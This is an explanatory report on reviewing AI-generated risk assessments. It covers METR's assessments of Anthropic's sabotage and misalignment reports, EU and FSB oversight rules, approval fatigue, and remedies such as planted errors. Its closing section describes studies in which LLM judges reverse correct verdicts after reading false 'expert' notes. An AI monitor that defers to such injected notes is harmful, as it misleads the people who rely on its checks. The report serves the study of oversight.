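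Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

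### Access by consent

A reviewer following Oregon's sign-off rule might spend a few minutes checking the dates and figures in a draft. METR spent weeks on a single subject, obtained evidence not in the public document, and told readers where it disagreed. It also took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, whereas companies pay their own financial auditors. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

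But unlike the British regulator Ofcom, which can demand records when it examines a platform's risk assessment, METR has no legal power to do so. Its access depends on an agreement with the company, and the terms have varied. For a preliminary assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

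| Review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to questions, one verification interview | Review before publication; no changes made |
| Automated research, May 2026 | Unpublished supplement, survey questions, internal review | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, model access for ten business days | Could edit the summary |
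| Misalignment, October 2026 | Internal report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
| Speed of research, November 2026 | Extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

Even an unused veto can influence a review, since a reviewer who hopes to be invited back may soften a criticism without being asked. METR published criticisms, which suggests that the veto did not silence it, but readers can't tell from them whether it left anything out. By November the veto was gone and METR controlled its own conclusions, though Anthropic still controlled which evidence readers saw.

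Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", and said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. METR has also worked with other developers, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to call such work auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with accounting standards, but METR has to decide what counts as adequate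 evidence while reviewing it, which makes it more important for readers to see that evidence.

### What the EU code of practice asks

In addition to its rules for high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a loss of control over AI or help with building biological weapons. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Anthropic has signed.

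Under the code, a company should have qualified, independent outsiders test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator. If it cannot find one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations, which is twice as long as METR had access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

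This requirement concerns tests of the model, so a company could satisfy it with evaluators who never read its risk report. Those evaluators could not have found the miscounted survey answer or the more hesitant private estimate.

Commitment 8 of the code deals with responsibility inside the company. European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, explains the four responsibilities that a company must assign. In a typical company, they might work like this:

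- **Risk ownership:** the head of research manages the risks of the models that the research department builds.
- **Support and monitoring:** a chief risk officer helps with the assessment and watches how well the department manages those risks.
- **Assurance:** internal auditors, with outside help where appropriate, check whether the whole process works.
- **Oversight:** a committee of the board supervises the process.

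The division of responsibilities matters because the head of research may want to release a model quickly and so has a reason to rate its risks as low. American bank supervisors require independent challenge for much the same reason. The code also requires companies to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a culture in which those people take a balanced approach to risk. The Commission's report concentrates on this division, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and provides a checklist for it.

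Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not done so when the report appeared.

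## Attempts to make review work, and the case against relying on it

METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks. Most organisations can spare only minutes or hours to review each AI-generated assessment, and some critics argue that such a quick review should not count as a safeguard.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, made this argument about government in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows some uses of facial recognition only if people meaningfully review the high-impact decisions.

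Green first objects that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The second objection, which follows from the first, is that requiring oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable if policymakers wrongly assume the oversight works. A county that would not let software decide alone which families to investigate might buy the same software if a call worker has to approve each result. If the worker then misses an error, the county and the vendor can blame the worker, who did not choose the tool and cannot fix it.

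That worker may also have had little time. In 2025 Green told the *Financial Times* that human overseers often have "many cases to review" on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

Green would let agencies keep using algorithms with human oversight, under stricter conditions. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Before the agency could use the algorithm, the public would have to review the justification, and the plan would need democratic approval. If an algorithm violates fundamental rights or cannot be trusted, Green thinks the agency should not use it even with a reviewer.

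Under this rule, Spain's Interior Ministry would have needed evidence that police officers could recognise women whose risk VioGén had underrated before giving officers the tool. It could have shown them old cases with known outcomes and counted how many of the dangerous ones they spotted. If they missed many, the ministry would have had reason to change the tool or the training before anyone's safety depended on them.

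The evidence for Green's first objection shows that review is unreliable, but not that it is useless. Green acknowledges that staff sometimes overrode many of an algorithm's errors, as the Allegheny hotline workers did. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors and overturns almost no correct assessments is still worth having. Green's second objection still holds, because an agency that believes its reviewers catch 90% of errors may buy a tool it would otherwise have rejected.

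A practical weakness of Green's rule is that the evidence can go out of date. Vendors update their models, errors become rarer, and reviewers who were alert during a six-week pilot may be less alert two years later. An agency would need to keep testing after approval.

### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the work of reviewing AI agents itself makes reviewers worse at it. Two of them work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the third works at the research institute Data & Society.

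Someone who uses an agent usually has to oversee it while doing their own work. The agent produces plans, searches and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. After enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

The user also gets less practice, as Bainbridge predicted in her 1983 argument about automation. An analyst who used to write flood assessments may lose some skill by only approving those an agent writes, and a new colleague who starts out using the agent may never learn to recognize a bad assessment.

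Training could make this worse. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of quality, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version of the model may produce more confident summaries that are easier to skim. Users would then check even less. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

Their evidence for the loss of skill is stronger but uneven. They draw on decades of research into automation, developers' reports that their own attention lapses, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The Polish colonoscopy study also suggests a loss of skill. Together these make some loss likely, but they don't show how quickly it happens to people who review risk assessments.

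One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users of a search engine judge the documents it returns, whereas users of an agent are asked to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This difference matters less for written assessments, which a reviewer can usually read without time pressure once the agent has finished.

Critics of relying on human review accept that better explanations and logs would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor the reviewer's judgment, and that no interface will help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks expertise.

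### Accountability instead of approval

Financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. In February 2026, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that financial firms thought traditional controls were under strain as generative and agentic systems moved into core processes. Three months later, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

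The FSB's June consultation report explains how a bank might do this. The FSB still considers human approval of every decision appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed, such as for health insurance claims. For highly autonomous agents, it describes a "human-in-command", who decides how much the system may do, sets its limits and manages its overall effect. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* says this is because reviewing agents' decisions one at a time does not scale. The FSB published its final report in October, according to a notice from the Bank of Japan.

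Accountability gives a bank a reason to look for errors, but someone still has to find them. A director who must answer for 30,000 credit assessments needs to know roughly how many are wrong. In its June report, the FSB expects institutions to assess whether their overseers are effective, and to have each system monitored by people who did not develop it.

Placing accountability higher up also answers part of Green's objection, since a bank responsible for the whole system cannot so easily blame a clerk for one bad approval. But the FSB says both institutions and individuals remain accountable, so a bank could still name the clerk as the responsible individual. Much depends on whether the clerk had the power to change the system.

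### What review can still offer

The simplest reply to the critics is that reviewers catch errors. In Sossavi and colleagues' mammogram experiment, for example, review reduced the error rate by about a third. Flaws in how review is arranged are therefore not a reason to go without it, unless the reviewers add as many errors as they remove.

Review also gives people someone to appeal to. The FSB lists this as a separate form of oversight, "contestability", with the example of a customer who challenges a loan refusal. Appeals have an advantage over routine checks because the customer may supply facts that neither the AI nor the clerk had, and because a disputed decision is more likely to be wrong.

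The second advantage can be large. If 5% of all assessments are wrong, reviewers reduce errors overall only if they are more than 19 times as likely to reject a wrong assessment as a correct one. If they review only disputed assessments, and 30% of those are wrong, the threshold falls to about 2.3 times. An ordinary reviewer could therefore do more good by hearing appeals than by checking every case.

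However, people mostly appeal against assessments that hurt them. A borrower whom a bank wrongly rates as safe has no reason to complain, and neither does a company whose AI system rates a dangerous product feature as low-risk. The people at risk may not know the assessment exists.

A third argument is that a person should remain responsible for decisions about other people. Unlike software, a named official can be questioned, can apologise and can lose their job. This is a good reason to identify who is responsible, but it doesn't require that person to approve each output. It is also fairer to hold someone responsible if they have enough time and authority to do the work.

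### The cost of careful review

In a hypothetical example, a company produces 30,000 AI-generated risk assessments a year, a volume in the same range as the "tens of thousands" of reviews that Meta reports. The company's AI gets 5% of the assessments wrong, or 1,500 a year, and a full-time reviewer can spend 1,500 hours a year on reviewing.

| Review | Hours a year | Full-time reviewers | Errors caught | Errors left |
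|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours each, catch rate 60% | 60,000 | 40 | 900 | 600 |
| 10 minutes each, catch rate 20% | 5,000 | 3.3 | 300 | 1,200 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |

The careful review needs about 37 more people and catches 600 more errors, so each extra error caught takes about 92 hours of work. That would be excessive for a misplaced warning about a new font, but a small effort for a feature that puts children in contact with abusers.

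These figures leave out wrongful overrides. If reviewers also overturn 1% of the 28,500 correct assessments, they add 285 errors. Careful review then leaves 885 errors, still far fewer than the 1,500 with no review. Quick review leaves 1,485, so a year's work by more than three people reduces the total by 15.

The two catch rates are assumptions. A company would have to measure its own catch rate at different review times before it could choose between them.

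### Six remedies

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to support reviewers and recommend combining several. They explain how most of these measures should work but give few test results. The FSB and other bodies recommend some of the same measures.

#### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can reserve human review for cases that are serious or whose AI output is uncertain. The FSB describes people stepping in when an output has a low confidence score. In the example above, the company could select 3,000 assessments, a tenth of the total, and review them for two hours each, which would take four reviewers.

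If the selected tenth contains 60% of the errors, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors they see catch 540 and leave 960. If the selection is no better than chance, they catch 90 and leave 1,410. The quick review of everything left 1,200. Ignoring wrongful overrides, selection does better only if the selected tenth contains more than a third of the errors.

The Swedish breast-screening trial gives this remedy the best support of the six, because the AI's score determined which mammograms a second radiologist read. One radiologist still read each of the others, so a company that leaves nine tenths of its assessments unread is taking a bigger risk, especially when the AI is confident but wrong. It can limit that risk by also sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the AI rated safe.

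#### Planting known errors

The British data protection regulator suggests testing reviewers with misleading information. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors "canaries" and propose that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, different work or more training. Airports use a similar method, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

Suppose the company plants 300 errors over a year. This raises the share of wrong assessments only from 5% to about 6%, so reviewers have little reason to become more alert. If they catch 180, their true catch rate is probably between 54% and 66%. But with 40 reviewers, each sees only seven or eight planted errors, which is too few to judge any one person's performance.

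A test with planted errors is only as useful as the errors chosen. METR made this point about Anthropic's tests of its auditing methods, where the planted faults were broad and easy to trigger. Real mistakes from past assessments make better test cases than invented ones, and the company should include omissions as well as false statements. It must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on the assessment.

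Planting errors measures review directly, but Mitchell and colleagues give no results showing that it makes reviewers better.

#### Blind second assessments

A company can also have a second person assess a sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. This person cannot be anchored by either. They also make their own list of risks, so they have a better chance of noticing risks the AI left out.

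The two sets of findings can also give an estimated catch rate when nobody knows the right answers in advance. Suppose the ordinary reviewers find 18 errors in a sample of 500 assessments, and the blind assessors find 20, of which 12 are the same. The ordinary reviewers caught 12 of the 20 errors that the blind assessors found, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The estimated total is

18 × 20 / 12 = 30 errors

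Together they found 26, so both groups missed about four. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The calculation assumes that errors hard for one group to find are not also hard for the other. If both groups tend to miss the same errors, the true total is higher than estimated and the catch rate is lower.

This calculation also requires someone to decide which disagreements were real errors. The method takes a lot of work, since each blind assessment starts from scratch, and it corrects errors only in the sample.

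Unlike the participants who judged first in the heart-sound trial, a blind assessor never sees the AI's answer, so cannot give up a correct answer for it. The case for blind assessment is based on this reasoning and on what is known about anchoring, not on a trial of its effect on risk assessments.

#### Showing the evidence before the conclusion

An easier way to reduce anchoring is to show the AI's rating last. The reviewer of a loan assessment would first see the applicant's income, debts and payment history, then the AI's reasons, and finally its rating. By then the reviewer should have some idea of what the rating ought to be.

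The study of default judgments supports citing the documents, but it tested the assistant as a whole, so it does not show whether the order of the information matters. If the AI selects the evidence, the reviewer's first impression will also miss anything the AI left out, such as an applicant's second job, so the reviewer needs access to the full file.

#### Logging time and overrides

Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking logs for signs that reviewers may have stopped paying attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when cases become more complex. A clerk who spends four minutes on both a one-page file and a 40-page file probably isn't reading the longer one. The researchers also propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when more is at stake.

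The FSB wants institutions to investigate reviewers who always approve an agent's recommendations, and those whose frequent overrides suggest a problem with the agent. These signs can have innocent explanations, such as reviewers working faster because they have learned where to look. A company can test whether the explanation is innocent by planting errors in the work it gives those reviewers.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that these logs are a form of workplace surveillance and that measuring people changes what they do. For example, if a manager sets a minimum of ten minutes per case, a clerk can leave the file open for that long without reading it. They call for more work on how to use such measures, and present their log of information requests as a new, untested proposal.

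#### Rotation and practice without AI

To keep their skills, reviewers can alternate between doing the same work with and without AI, or rotate to other tasks. Rotation also gives them a rest from approving outputs. The colonoscopy study suggests why practice might be necessary, but it did not test whether practice prevents the decline in skill. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of rotation.

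If each of the company's 40 reviewers spent one day in ten assessing cases unaided, the company would lose the work of four reviewers. It could recover much of that work by using the unaided assessments as the blind second assessments, as long as no reviewer reassessed a case they had already reviewed with the AI.

### A second AI as reviewer

A second AI system could read all 30,000 assessments without fatigue. The FSB expects AI systems to be used more often in this kind of role, monitoring performance and alerting people to problems. Developers already use language models to judge other models' work, and two studies from 2026 tested whether those judgments are independent.

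Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt also contained a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text. They attempted 192,000 evaluations in all.

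Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with the note than without it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell most, by 0.7 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.4 points, while one small Llama model's scores did not clearly change. Because the note contained several pieces of information, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number.

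Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested judges on real company data that people had already labelled. Notes containing a wrong label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct judgements to the wrong label. A warning to disregard the note improved accuracy in this test but did not reduce the effect on numerical scores.

Those judges could only read. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested judges that could also run code, query databases and inspect files to find out whether another AI agent had completed its task. The researchers first recorded each judge's majority verdict from three attempts, then repeated the test with a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

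Judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after reading the note, depending on the model and the type of task. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved successfully, as the task required, and then failed the work because the "expert" had failed it. Even when the remark came from someone who admitted to having "only skimmed" the work, judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

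In between two thirds and three quarters of these harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. These models changed correct verdicts somewhat more often when they had taken more investigative steps, though harder cases may have needed more steps. Brown and colleagues tried simple countermeasures, which reduced the harmful reversals but also made the judges ignore some notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

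Notes claiming failure were more persuasive than notes claiming success on four of the five sets of tasks. If that holds for risk assessments, such notes would more easily mislead a second AI into raising a false alarm than into missing a danger, but the study did not test risk ratings. Models newer than those in either study may also be less swayed by such notes.

Both results suggest giving the second AI the case file without the first AI's rating or anyone's approval. People can then examine the cases where the two systems disagree.

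Suppose each system is wrong on 1,500 of the company's 30,000 assessments, each of which has two possible answers, and both are wrong on the same 600. The systems then disagree on 1,800 cases, and 2.4 reviewers could examine each case for two hours. If the reviewers catch 60% of the 900 errors that only the first AI made, and never side with the second when the first is right, 960 errors remain.

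The 600 shared errors never reach a reviewer, because the two systems agree on them. Shared errors may be common, since Shi and colleagues found that two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. To find them, the company would still need people to assess a random sample of the cases where both systems agree.
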